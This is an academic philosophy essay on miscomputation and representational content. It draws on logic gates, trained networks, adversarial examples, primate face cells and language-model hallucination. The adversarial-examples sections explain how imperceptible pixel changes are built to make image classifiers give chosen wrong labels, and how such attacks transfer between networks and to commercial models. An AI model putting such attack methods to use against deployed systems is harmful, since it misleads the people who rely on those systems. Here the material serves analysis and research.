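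Facchin argues that mathematical contents are as indeterminate as the contents of a frog's visual states. He imagines a device that adds numbers from 1 to 9. We can also interpret its states as American presidents, so that 7 + 9 = 16 becomes a function that takes Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln. The rest of a circuit doesn't settle how to interpret a gate, because we can swap "true" and "false" throughout. For example, if we attach a NOT gate to Shagrir's gate, the pair computes NOR under one assignment and NAND under the other. Sometimes the function is the same under both assignments but the contents are still indeterminate. A gate that turns high voltage into low and low into high computes NOT either way, so knowing its function doesn't tell us which voltage means "true".

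Egan can accept this kind of indeterminacy in cognitive content because she keeps cognitive content out of the theory proper. Facchin points out that mathematical content is part of the theory, so she cannot treat it the same way. He also sees a circularity. If a system computes a function because its states represent numbers, then computing that function cannot also be what makes them represent those numbers. Cummins would avoid the circularity by explaining representation in terms of computation, but Facchin argues that no existing account of physical computation then gives each system a determinate mathematical content. He concludes that mathematical contents cannot be wrong, since misrepresentation requires determinate content.

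That conclusion does not follow in the cases he describes. Let *g*(*a*) be the state that should follow input state *a*, and let *I* be any interpretation that assigns different contents to different states. Under *I*, the correct value for *I*(*a*) is *I*(*g*(*a*)). If the device goes into some other state *b*, then

*I*(*b*) ≠ *I*(*g*(*a*)),

so the value is wrong whichever interpretation we choose. Suppose Shagrir's gate receives high and low and, because of a fault, puts out low. Read as OR, it has given "false" for "true or false". Read as AND, it has given "true" for "false and true". Both are mistakes. Likewise, if Facchin's adder goes from 7 and 9 to the state for 15, it has also gone from Jackson and Harrison to Buchanan instead of Lincoln. The content is therefore definite enough for error here.

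The choice of interpretation does matter if a gate is judged against a named function, such as AND. Suppose a customer orders an AND gate without saying which voltage means "true", and the supplier sends Shagrir's gate. When one input is high and the other low, it outputs high. If high means "true", this output is wrong, because "true and false" should give "false". If low means "true", the output means "false" and is correct. How voltages are grouped can also affect whether an output is correct. For example, 3 volts counts as high if high begins at 2.5 volts, but not if it begins at 4.

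According to Shagrir, Egan replies to Facchin in her 2025 book by dismissing deviant groupings and interpretations because they explain nothing. She writes that mathematical content serves "to characterize the causal organization" that underlies the capacity to be explained. This reply rules out the interpretation involving presidents, since nobody would explain a calculator's usefulness by the order in which presidents served. Shagrir answers that it doesn't rule out either interpretation of his gate, because OR and AND each explain something.

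In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan replies that the arm behaves differently in the two arrangements because the gate receives different voltages, and that how the gate responds to each voltage is a fact about its own causal organization. The relevant facts outside the gate are also causal, and none of them are about what represents what. She accepts that we can interpret the gate as OR under some input voltages and as AND under others. But she thinks that once we have specified what the gate does under each voltage, content determines nothing further about its computational description.

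Egan seems right that we can describe the gate and the arm completely without saying what any voltage represents. But a complete description of what a gate does doesn't classify any of its outputs as mistakes. If the gate gives a different output on hot days, that output is part of its behavior under those conditions. Her 2017 chapter denies that a physical description can tell us when a mechanism has miscalculated. To account for miscomputation, she has to say which of the gate's responses are normal, and the reply to Shagrir doesn't address this. The most natural way is to ask which responses explain how the arm manages its task, which requires a task but not content.

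### Is there such a thing as miscomputation?

Philosophers of computing have proposed several standards. In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) discusses a gate that once computed AND but has become too sensitive to voltage and now computes OR. Most philosophers who have written about miscomputation would say the gate miscomputes whenever only one input is high.

Gualtiero Piccinini, whose 2015 book *Physical Computation* Dewhurst discusses, would say so because he thinks a computer is a mechanism with the function of computing, and like a heart, it keeps its function even when it fails to perform it. He says that a system miscomputes when it does not follow every step of the procedure it is supposed to follow until it produces the correct output. He also allows that people can judge a machine against its designer's intention, its blueprint, or what the factory actually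 built, and that programmers and users can introduce errors too. These judgments may conflict. If a designer wants an AND gate but draws an OR gate by mistake, and the factory follows the drawing, the gate matches the blueprint but not the designer's intention.

Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013) also argues that malfunction is only one type of miscomputation. Other types include mistakes (e.g. an engineer misunderstands what the designer wants), failures (e.g. a programmer implements a good design badly) and slips (e.g. syntax errors). The standard in each case comes from a specification of what the system is for. But Fresco and Primiero hold that a computer can make only errors of functioning, so they attribute the other errors to the people who made it.

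Dewhurst reports that Chris Tucker compares a mechanism's proper function with its actual function. The proper function is what the mechanism is supposed to do, given natural selection or a designer's intentions, and the actual function is what its present physical structure makes it do. The oversensitive gate's proper function is AND but its actual function is OR, and for Tucker this mismatch is the miscomputation. His account applies to brains as easily as to gates, but it depends on the kind of history that realists about content rely on.

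Dewhurst himself thinks the gate is computing correctly. A component has no access to its designer's intentions, and it follows a rule only in the sense that it responds to its inputs as its physical structure makes it respond. The gate's structure has changed, so it now follows a different rule. Dewhurst is happy to call it a malfunctioning component, but he denies that it has computed anything wrongly. If a machine overheats and stops, it is no longer computing at all. Errors of design and use are not miscomputations either, because the fault lies with a person. He quotes Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century and complained that people had twice asked him whether a machine would give the right answers if someone put in the wrong figures. (The goggles put the wrong figures into the reaching system.)

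Dewhurst's view works well for lasting changes like the one in the gate, but it is less convincing for a momentary fault. Suppose a stray particle strikes an adder while it is adding 2 and 3. The output should be 101, the binary numeral for 5, but one digit flips and the adder gives 111, or 7. A moment later it adds 2 and 3 again and gets 5. Dewhurst would have to say that the adder followed a new rule for an instant or briefly stopped computing. But a rule that a machine follows once, by accident, explains nothing about the machine. Nor does the adder seem to have stopped computing, since it took in two numerals and put out a third, so it is simpler to say that it added wrongly.

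Dewhurst is right, though, that a device's physical structure doesn't contain the standard by which people call its output wrong. Piccinini and Tucker wouldn't disagree, since they look to functions that a device can have without performing them. Egan can also agree and still say that the drifted gate miscomputes, provided AND is the function that explained why the circuit containing the gate used to work.

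### What a trained network computes

Programmers usually decide what function a program should compute before they write it. A neural network acquires its function by training, which adjusts numbers called weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A very small network could take two numbers, multiply each by a weight and add the results. Suppose that its developers want it to add, but train it only on pairs of equal numbers, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. Weights of 1.1 and 0.9 fit these examples perfectly, because 1.1*x* + 0.9*x* = 2*x*. Given 2 and 3, the trained network returns

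1.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.9.

This is the wrong sum, but the network did every multiplication and addition correctly, so it returned the right value of the function its weights define. If a fault in the chip had made it return 7.9, it would have miscomputed that function as well as addition. The case resembles Kripke's because the examples fit both addition and a deviant rule, and training happened to produce the deviant one.

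A language model does the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale. Its weights define a function from a piece of text to a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program then typically picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities. When a model gives the wrong year for a battle, the hardware has almost always computed the probabilities correctly, apart from small rounding errors. Picking an unlikely token is not a miscomputation, because the function's output is the whole set of probabilities. A damaged chip or a bug in the code that runs the model can produce different probabilities from those the weights define, but most false answers have other causes.

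Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, argue that a trained model has no functional specification of its own, because its function comes from training. They therefore consider the model together with the examples and program used to train it. They class a badly chosen set of examples, like the pairs of equal numbers, as an error of design. A mismatch between the model's answer and the true one is an error of prediction, a kind they treat as unavoidable in machine learning. In an error of justification, the answer is right for a bad reason. For example, one classifier told wolves from dogs by the background, because the wolves in its training pictures often stood in snow.

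Buda and colleagues classify all these as miscomputations, but they recognize that whether something counts as one depends on which function it is compared with. They give the example of a system that labels faces as male or female, trained only on men with masculine features and women with feminine ones. If it labels a man with feminine features as female, the label is wrong but fits the pattern in the training examples. The reverse is true if it labels him as male. Either label could be a correct computation of the function that the weights define. But if the developers wanted the system to label every face correctly, labeling him as female is a miscomputation of the function they intended. They could not have written that function down, which is why they needed to train a network.

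Engineers store a network's weights in a file, so they can run the same file on another machine to check whether the first one computed the function correctly. Nobody has such a file for a brain. When alcohol changes how someone's neurons respond, we have no separate record to tell us whether it has disrupted the old function or replaced it with a new one. A theorist who says that the drinker's brain miscalculated a reach is relying on what the brain usually manages to do. An engineer can judge a network by its usual success too, but she can also check it against the file. A network that gives a false answer usually passes that check, because it has correctly computed the function its weights specify.

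## Whether failures can be explained without content

Egan thinks the theory proper can explain why a system fails without appealing to cognitive content. Facchin offers image classifiers as a counterexample. He argues that engineers know the function such a network computes but cannot explain some of its errors without mentioning what it represents.

### The ostrich pictures

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a change too small for people to notice can make a good classifier give the wrong label. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one set, a network called AlexNet labeled photographs of various things correctly before they were altered, but labeled all of them "ostrich" afterward.

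To make such a picture, they took a photograph *x*, chose a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* for which

*f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

where *f* is the classifier's function and every pixel has to stay between 0 and 1.

Tiny changes to an image can add up to a large effect on a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. It outputs "ostrich" if the total is above 0 and "bus" otherwise, and a photograph of a bus gives −4. If we raise every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.005 and lower every other pixel by the same amount, nobody would see the difference. But each change adds 0.0005 to the total, so together they add 5, which brings the total to 1 and changes the label to "ostrich". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about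 0.05.

Facchin points out that these errors came as a surprise, although the people who build classifiers know what function the classifiers compute. If mathematical contents explained the errors, he argues, someone should have predicted them. But Szegedy and colleagues could search for the pictures only because they had the function, which let them work out how changing each pixel would affect the output. Someone can know a function's rule without knowing all its values, just as someone who knows how to multiply may still be surprised that 111,111,111 times itself is 12,345,678,987,654,321. Researchers could predict the errors from the function once they calculated its values for these odd inputs.

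Facchin has a stronger argument. A picture altered to cause an error in one network often causes errors in others too, which researchers call transfer. The networks may have different numbers of layers, and even two identically built networks end up with different weights if they start training from different random values. Facchin counts the weights among a network's mathematical contents. Misses in reaching vary with the mathematical contents, but he argues that the errors caused by altered pictures stay the same when those contents vary, so the contents cannot explain transfer.

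Egan could object that only inputs and outputs have mathematical contents, and that these are the same when two networks give the same wrong label to the same picture. But an explanation of the failure should also explain why two functions with very different weights agree on a strange answer, and this objection only restates that they do.

Facchin adds that researchers' proposed explanations mention cognitive content. The researchers cannot be using it as a stopgap while they look for the function, because they already have the function. He also doubts that the ecological component can help. A classifier's only contact with the world is its data, and he takes the 2013 experiments to suggest that changing the training data leaves transfer intact.

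### Two halves of a set of digits

The results of those experiments give this last claim little support. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in half. Networks A and B had layers of different sizes and learned from the first half. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the second half. All three made errors on about 2% of ordinary test pictures. The researchers altered the test pictures just enough to make one network wrong about all of them, then gave them to the other two. They also tried larger alterations.

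| Altered pictures | Errors by the other network trained on the first half | Errors by C, trained on the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Made for A, smallest change | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B, smallest change | 6.25% | 5.1% |
| Made for A, larger change | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, larger change | 96% | 22% |

Random noise of either size caused errors on fewer than 3% of the pictures. Transfer to C was therefore real, but in every row it was weaker than transfer to the network trained on the same pictures, and much weaker with the larger changes. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the pictures' "effectiveness decreases considerably" on a separate training set. Their error rates include any wrong label, so they do not show that different networks made the same mistake.

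There is also no reason to expect transfer to C to disappear, because both halves came from one collection and the sevens in one half look much like the sevens in the other. The experiment changed which digits a network learned from, but it barely changed the statistical regularities among them. Testing whether those regularities matter would require an experiment that changes them.

### Features that people cannot see

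Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made such a change. They define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to a picture. Let the label *y* be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that on average

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0.

Suppose a fine texture makes *f* equal 1 in 80% of cat pictures and −1 in 80% of dog pictures. If cats are labelled 1 and dogs −1, the average of *f* times the label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the feature is useful. If an invisible change to a picture can always reverse the texture, an attacker can lower the average to −1. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature like this useful but non-robust. A classifier learns to rely on it as readily as on ears or tails, because training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label.

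They tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph until an ordinary classifier gave it a different label, then assigned it that label, so a picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labeled a cat. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with their normal labels. When the new labels had been chosen at random, the network was right 63.3% of the time. In another version, all the pictures in a class got the same wrong label, so everything a person could see in them pointed to the wrong answer. The network was still right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The invisible alterations must have contained patterns that go with the new labels in ordinary photographs.

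This suggests why errors transfer. Networks that learn from separate samples of the same kind of data will probably rely on the same patterns, so a change to those patterns will affect them all. Ilyas and colleagues compared five types of network and found that errors transferred most often to the types that learned best from the mislabeled pictures. They also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built alterations that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn to classify from them.

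They then tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures. A network trained in the ordinary way on the filtered pictures was accurate and much harder to attack. Changing the training data can therefore change how a network responds to altered pictures, contrary to what Facchin supposes.

Facchin thinks this explanation relies indirectly on cognitive content. He says that the definition of a feature is meant to capture the everyday idea of representing a property of an object, and that people decide which alterations count as small. The second point is correct, but it concerns what needs explaining, which is why two pictures that look the same to us get different labels. The explanation itself involves a pattern, its correlation with a label, and the effect of training, none of which has an accuracy condition. The labels don't even have to be true, since a network learned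 to recognize cats from pictures of dogs and other things labeled "cat".

A theorist could also assign the network's output a content other than *cat*. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether non-robust features are "real" aspects of the world. If they are, the output could represent a pattern that usually comes with cats. The altered picture of a dog contains that pattern, so the output is accurate if it represents the pattern but mistaken if it represents a cat. Ilyas and colleagues make a related point when they call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon, because people choose the notion of similarity that makes them look like mistakes. Egan says something similar about frogs and pellets.

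### Guessing the machine's label

The other explanation that Facchin discusses mentions content more openly. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments in which 1,800 people looked at pictures that had misled classifiers. In the first, people saw 48 meaningless patterns that AlexNet had labeled as familiar objects. They guessed which of two labels AlexNet had given each pattern and were right 74% of the time, against 50% for chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people distinguish looking like something from looking to *be* that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without looking to be one. A classifier cannot make this distinction, because it has to choose the best label on its list.

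Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data and found much less agreement than the original report suggested. When people had 48 labels to choose from, they chose the machine's label for about 10% of the pictures, against 2% expected by chance, and none of the 335 participants chose it for as many as half. They also ran a new experiment with ten of the pictures and four labels for each. People picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time when the other labels were chosen at random, but only 28.5% of the time when the other labels shared some obvious visual feature with the picture. Chance would give 25%. For example, the machine's label for a picture of a bright orange curve was "volcano". People could rule out labels that had nothing to do with orange curves, but "lighter" and "table lamp" seemed just as plausible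 as "volcano".

These results weaken the idea that people and classifiers see the same things in the pictures. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people could decipher alterations too small to see, and those cases most need an explanation. Their suggestion about the list of labels still stands, but a deflationist can restate it without appealing to content. The classifier's function has no output for "none of these", so its probabilities have to add up to 1 across the labels it has, even for a meaningless pattern.

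### Different weights, the same angles

Errors still transfer between current systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes pictures that researchers altered using publicly available networks and then gave to commercial models. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking both answered that an original and its altered copy showed different people.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, explain how networks with different weights can make the same error. A network often has to store more features than it has dimensions. It stores each feature as a direction, and because the directions can't all be at right angles, the features interfere with one another. The network reads off a feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the stored total, multiplying matching coordinates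 and adding the results.

Suppose a network stores evidence for "cat", "dog" and "ship" in only two dimensions. A picture contains 1 unit of evidence for a cat, 0.8 for a dog and none for a ship. Someone then adds 0.2 units of evidence for a ship. The picture still contains more evidence for a cat than for anything else, but the label depends on the directions in which the network stores each kind of evidence.

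| Network | Cat | Dog | Ship | Cat score | Dog score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.88 | 0.96 | dog |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.8, −0.6) | 0.88 | 0.96 | dog |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.16 | 0.68 | cat |

In Network 1, the ship's direction points partly toward "dog" and partly away from "cat", so the added evidence changes the label. Network 2 shares no directions with Network 1, but it makes the same error because the angles between its directions are the same. Network 3 shares two of its three directions with Network 1 and does not make the error. Comparing the weights one by one would not reveal this pattern, but it follows from the mathematics. This seems the best answer to Facchin's claim that the errors do not correlate with anything in the mathematical contents.

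Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea in very small networks. Each input was a list of numbers in seven groups, and the network had to pick the group with the largest total after compressing the input to two dimensions. The researchers varied how the groups were correlated in the training data and compared 45 pairs of networks in each condition. When the groups were independent, networks arranged their directions differently, and 5% of the successful attacks on one network transferred to another. When the groups were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlation covered all the groups, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. When a network had as many dimensions as groups, all 1,000 attempts to cause an error failed.

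The numbers in these lists did not stand for anything in the world, so we cannot cite cognitive content to explain the networks' errors. Yet the networks did make errors, and the errors transferred. The standard of correctness was purely mathematical, since the correct answer was the group with the largest total.

Stevinson and colleagues found that real image classifiers trained from different random starting points also arrange their labels at similar angles, but they say this kind of interference is only one possible cause of adversarial errors. Other recent work also traces transfer to what networks have in common. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related designs that learn to pick out similar features. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that one attack method transfers mainly between detectors of similar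 design, while transfer with another depends more on whether the detectors learned from the same data.

### What the ecological component can explain

Egan's best reply to Facchin is that the regularities in training data are facts about the environment. In ordinary photographs, a certain fine texture correlates with cats, so a network's internal response to that texture does too. When an attacker adds the texture to a picture of a dog, the response occurs without a cat, much as a frog's cells fire at a pellet. Other networks respond the same way because they learned from photographs with the same texture. The theory proper includes the correlation between the response and cats in its ecological component, and the function and the network's design in its other components, all without reference to what anything represents.

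Egan describes the ecological component as covering "robust" correlations, meaning those that hold reliably in the normal environment. It can therefore cover non-robust features, such as a texture that is a reliable sign of cats in ordinary photographs even though it is easy to tamper with.

The reply requires Egan to add the networks' training history. A correlation between texture and cats helps explain why one network makes an error, but to explain why many networks make it, we also have to know that training made them all sensitive to the texture. Egan doesn't think a computational theory has to explain a system's origins, so she could include this history in the theory proper or leave it to a separate theory of learning. Either way, it is a causal history, although a realist like Shea would say it also gives the networks' outputs accuracy conditions.

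Facchin could still point out that we need some interpretation to say that two networks made the *same* error. One network's seventh output and another's third may both be called "ostrich", and nothing in the numbers alone matches them up. But we can match them causally, because each was paired with photographs of ostriches during training. The altered pictures therefore don't show that we need cognitive content to explain failure, though they do show that a list of a network's weights explains very little until someone relates it to the data.

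### Face cells

Heemskerk argues from neuroscience that content belongs in the theory proper. He accepts two conditions that Egan sets: scientists must classify states partly by their content, and a natural relation, not the explainer's convenience, must determine that content. He thinks a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets both.

Chang and Tsao recorded from cells in macaque monkeys that respond strongly to faces. They marked landmarks such as the eyes and hairline on photographs of 200 faces and summarized the positions in 25 numbers, which they called "shape". Another 25 numbers described "appearance", which is the texture and color that remain once shape is set aside. A cell's firing rate followed a simple rule, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes as

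*r* = **c** · **f** + *c*₀.

Here **f** is the list of numbers that describes the face, **c** is the list of weights the cell gives them (its preferred axis), and *c*₀ is a constant. Cells in one region gave weight mostly to shape, and cells in another mostly to appearance. From about 200 cells, the researchers could reconstruct the face a monkey had seen.

Suppose one number for shape and one for appearance are enough to describe a face, and *c*₀ is 0. A shape cell has the axis (2, 0) and an appearance cell (0, 2). For the face (3, 1), the shape cell fires at 6 and the appearance cell at 2. Heemskerk argues that both cells compute the same function, a dot product, and that Chang and Tsao distinguish them by what they represent.

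But the two cells compute different functions of the face, since one doubles the first number and the other doubles the second. Heemskerk anticipates this and replies that no mathematical principle explains why a cell's axis has the values it has, because those values depend on which aspects of a face the cell responds to. That is true, but a cell responds to an aspect of a face when its firing correlates with that aspect, and Egan's account already includes such correlations. Drayson (2025) argues similarly in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* that observing any neuron's activity is not yet observing a representation, because researchers still have to establish that the activity has content.

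Heemskerk thinks the ecological component contains too many correlations to do this job. Faces are correlated with hands, for example, but hands play no part in recognizing faces. He therefore limits content to what the cells can pick up and what later parts of the brain can read from their firing. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells that receive its signal treat every rate above 50 as 50. A researcher could use a recording of the neuron to distinguish the colors, but the brain could not use its firing to do so, so the difference is not part of the content.

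This restriction usefully excludes many candidates that correlation alone would allow. But it is entirely causal, so Egan could accept it and still deny that it gives the firing an accuracy condition. Heemskerk concedes that researchers have not yet tested whether the monkey's brain reads the cells the way Chang and Tsao did. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, a commentary on their study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) deny that the study "cracked the code" for recognizing individual faces.

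### A face in a wall socket

Heemskerk's argument about how monkeys recognize faces can be extended to some mistakes. Suppose noise makes the shape cell fire at 8 instead of 6. If later areas recover the shape by halving the rate, they get 4 when the correct value is 3. If the way these areas read the cell determines its content, then the firing is false regardless of any theorist's interests.

Egan could explain the same mistake by saying that the later areas respond as they normally would to a face with a shape value of 4. She could explain other confusions similarly. According to *Simple and complex cells revisited* (2023), face cells do not respond to differences at right angles to their axes, so the shape cell fires at 6 for faces described by (3, 1) and (3, 5). If someone silenced the appearance cells, a monkey would presumably confuse the two faces, and the firing rates would explain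 why. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* uses Chang and Tsao's rule to predict how well researchers can identify a face from the cells' firing when a second face is in view. The prediction depends on the firing rates and the rule, but not on whether any of the firing is true or false.

The argument helps least with the most familiar mistake, seeing a face where there is none. Suppose a monkey looks at a wall socket whose holes are arranged like eyes and a mouth. If the cells represent that arrangement of shapes, they are accurate. They are mistaken only if they represent a face. But Heemskerk says that Chang and Tsao never define "face" technically, and he accepts that describing these cells as representing faces is merely a gloss. So on his own account, the mistake about the socket is still relative to a gloss.

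More recent recordings show that a single face cell does not compute the one fixed dot product that the earlier account implied. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed macaques 1,525 pictures of faces and 1,392 of other objects. For roughly the first tenth of a second, a typical face cell used much the same axis for both, and the axis pointed toward faces. The axis for faces then changed, while the axis for objects stayed the same. In 62% of the cells in one region, the face axis reversed direction along the main dimensions. A face cell's firing thus helps first to detect a face and then to tell it from other faces.

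Shi and colleagues found a weaker switch when the monkeys saw objects that merely resemble faces. This might give a realist what Heemskerk's argument lacks. If a socket set off the switch, and later areas then used the cells' firing differently, those areas would be extracting the details of an individual face from something that is not a face. The brain itself would be treating the socket as a face, whatever anyone called the cells. To test this, researchers would have to record how later areas use the firing before and after the switch.

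## Hallucination as a failure of fit

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. Researchers call such answers hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact. In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) prefer "confabulation", the medical term for producing false memories without meaning to deceive, partly because "hallucination" suggests that the model perceives something that isn't there.

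If we apply Egan's account to language models, a model that hallucinates has almost certainly computed its usual function correctly, but the result did not suit the person who asked. The cause may be a mismatch between what training rewards and what is true, between the training text and the present world, or between developers' tests and the work people give the model.

### A date for a stranger

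A language model's function gives probabilities for only one token at a time, so a program has to run it again after adding each token to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. Suppose the training text never mentions the birthday of a woman named Ana Petrov. After "Ana Petrov was born on", the function might give each month a probability of 1/12, and after "March" it might give each day 1/31. The probability of "March 7" is then

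1/12 × 1/31 = 1/372.

Developers shape the function in two stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the weights so that the function gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in a huge collection of text. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the function gave to what came next. If the function spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the penalty for Ana Petrov's birthday is about 5.9, whichever day it is. If it gives 90% to March 7 and spreads the rest evenly, the penalty averages about 8.2 across the 365 possible birthdays. When the text contains no information about her birthday, the even spread is the best prediction.

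The program still has to pick a date, and it will be wrong about 364 times in 365, even if it always picks the most probable one. So the false sentence comes from a correct computation of probabilities that nobody could improve without finding out when she was born.

The same procedure works well for Albert Einstein. Many documents give his birthday, nearly all of them correctly, so the most probable date is also the true one. This correlation between probable sentences and facts belongs in what Egan calls the ecological component. It explains why a function that predicts text is often good enough for answering questions. The procedure fails for Ana Petrov because this correlation is absent in her case.

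In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the weights using example answers, human ratings and automatic scores. Kalai and colleagues note that this reduces some falsehoods learned from training text, such as conspiracy theories. But pretraining rewards true sentences only to the extent that they are probable, and it treats novels the same way as news reports. Berberette and colleagues imagine a model trained on both medical literature and fiction that mixes the two when someone asks it a medical question.

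### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that pretraining would lead to errors such as hallucinations even if the training text contained no false statements. Their proof connects producing text with the simpler job of judging whether a given text is valid.

They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. They then imagine a quiz. Half of its items are valid texts, which come up as often as they do in training, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz if we count it as accepting every text to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. The theorem is

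error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The error rate on the left is how often the model produces a text in *E*. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and those texts' share of the training text.

Suppose that the only texts are statements of the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally common. There are 1,000 valid texts and 364,000 errors. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays, and for the other 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over all the dates. On the quiz it accepts the 800 true statements it has learned and rejects everything else. Its only mistakes are to reject 200 true statements, which make up a fifth of the valid half and so a tenth of the whole quiz. It gives the texts it accepts 80% of its probability, which is also their share of the training text, so δ is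 0. The theorem therefore requires an error rate of at least

2 × 0.1 − 1/364 ≈ 0.197.

The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199, so the bound is very close.

A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly, and its δ would be close to 1. Pretraining pushes δ toward 0, because if the model gave the texts it accepts too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would reduce the penalty. Consistent with this, OpenAI tested the pretrained GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found it well calibrated.

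The set *E* can contain anything. If it contains misspelled texts, the theorem is about spelling mistakes, which models rarely make because spelling has patterns they can learn. The theorem is about hallucination only when someone puts false statements in *E*. Egan describes much the same division between the mathematics and a standard of correctness. Sorting statements into true and false requires knowing what they mean, as a realist could point out, but these are the meanings of sentences in a public language. The proof doesn't refer to what any state inside the model represents.

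A function may also fit a task badly because the model's design rules out a better function. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". Its prediction depends only on "out of", so it must give "her" the same probability *q* in both cases. Its error rate is 1 − *q* on the first sentence and *q* on the second, which averages to 1/2 whatever *q* is.

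Letter counting is a more recent example. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Models receive words as tokens (here perhaps D/EEP/SEE/K), not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

### Facts that appear only once

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues would then expect a pretrained model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

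The model may still get those 200 right, since it may have memorized them. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds and 200 of them belonged to species she saw only once, there are probably many other species that she narrowly missed. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird will belong to a species new to her is 200/1,000, or a fifth. Likewise, about a fifth of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the training text never gave, and for these the model can only guess.

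The theorem itself is more cautious than this estimate. If *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and *N* is the number of examples, then for birthdays, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

With 1,000 examples, the third term is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100 million examples, an *s* of 0.2 and a δ of 0, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%.

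The result assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions come up as often as they did in training. Real text breaks these assumptions in ways that Kalai and colleagues expect to produce more errors. They also assume that each answer is random, so that nothing else in the text gives a clue to it. This is nearly true of birthdays, although someone called Noelle is probably more likely than most to have been born in December.

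The assumption about calibration matters most. The bound applies to pretrained models, and post-training can make a model output "I don't know" much more often than its training text does. A question-answering database that returns "I don't know" for everything it doesn't contain never hallucinates. The result therefore does not show that the products people use must hallucinate, although the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper on an earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, sounds more general.

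The theory doesn't explain every common kind of hallucination either. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, as the theory predicts, because capitals appear repeatedly in the training text. But books and articles also tend to appear many times, in catalogs, on authors' web pages and in other people's references, and models often invent them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that this does not contradict the bound, which only sets a minimum. They suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database. The same is probably true of court decisions.

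### A world that has moved on

Suppose a town elects a new mayor after a model's developers have finished collecting its training text. Every document they collected named the old mayor correctly, and the model learned them perfectly, but it now gives the wrong name. The probable text was true when people wrote it, but the world has changed since, as it did when someone moved the charger that Shea's robot had learned to find.

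The theorem does not cover this kind of error, because it treats the set of valid texts as fixed. Kalai and colleagues do discuss a related problem, in which people ask questions unlike anything in the training text. Their example is whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. A model trained on many comparisons in which one thing really was heavier may answer that the lead is.

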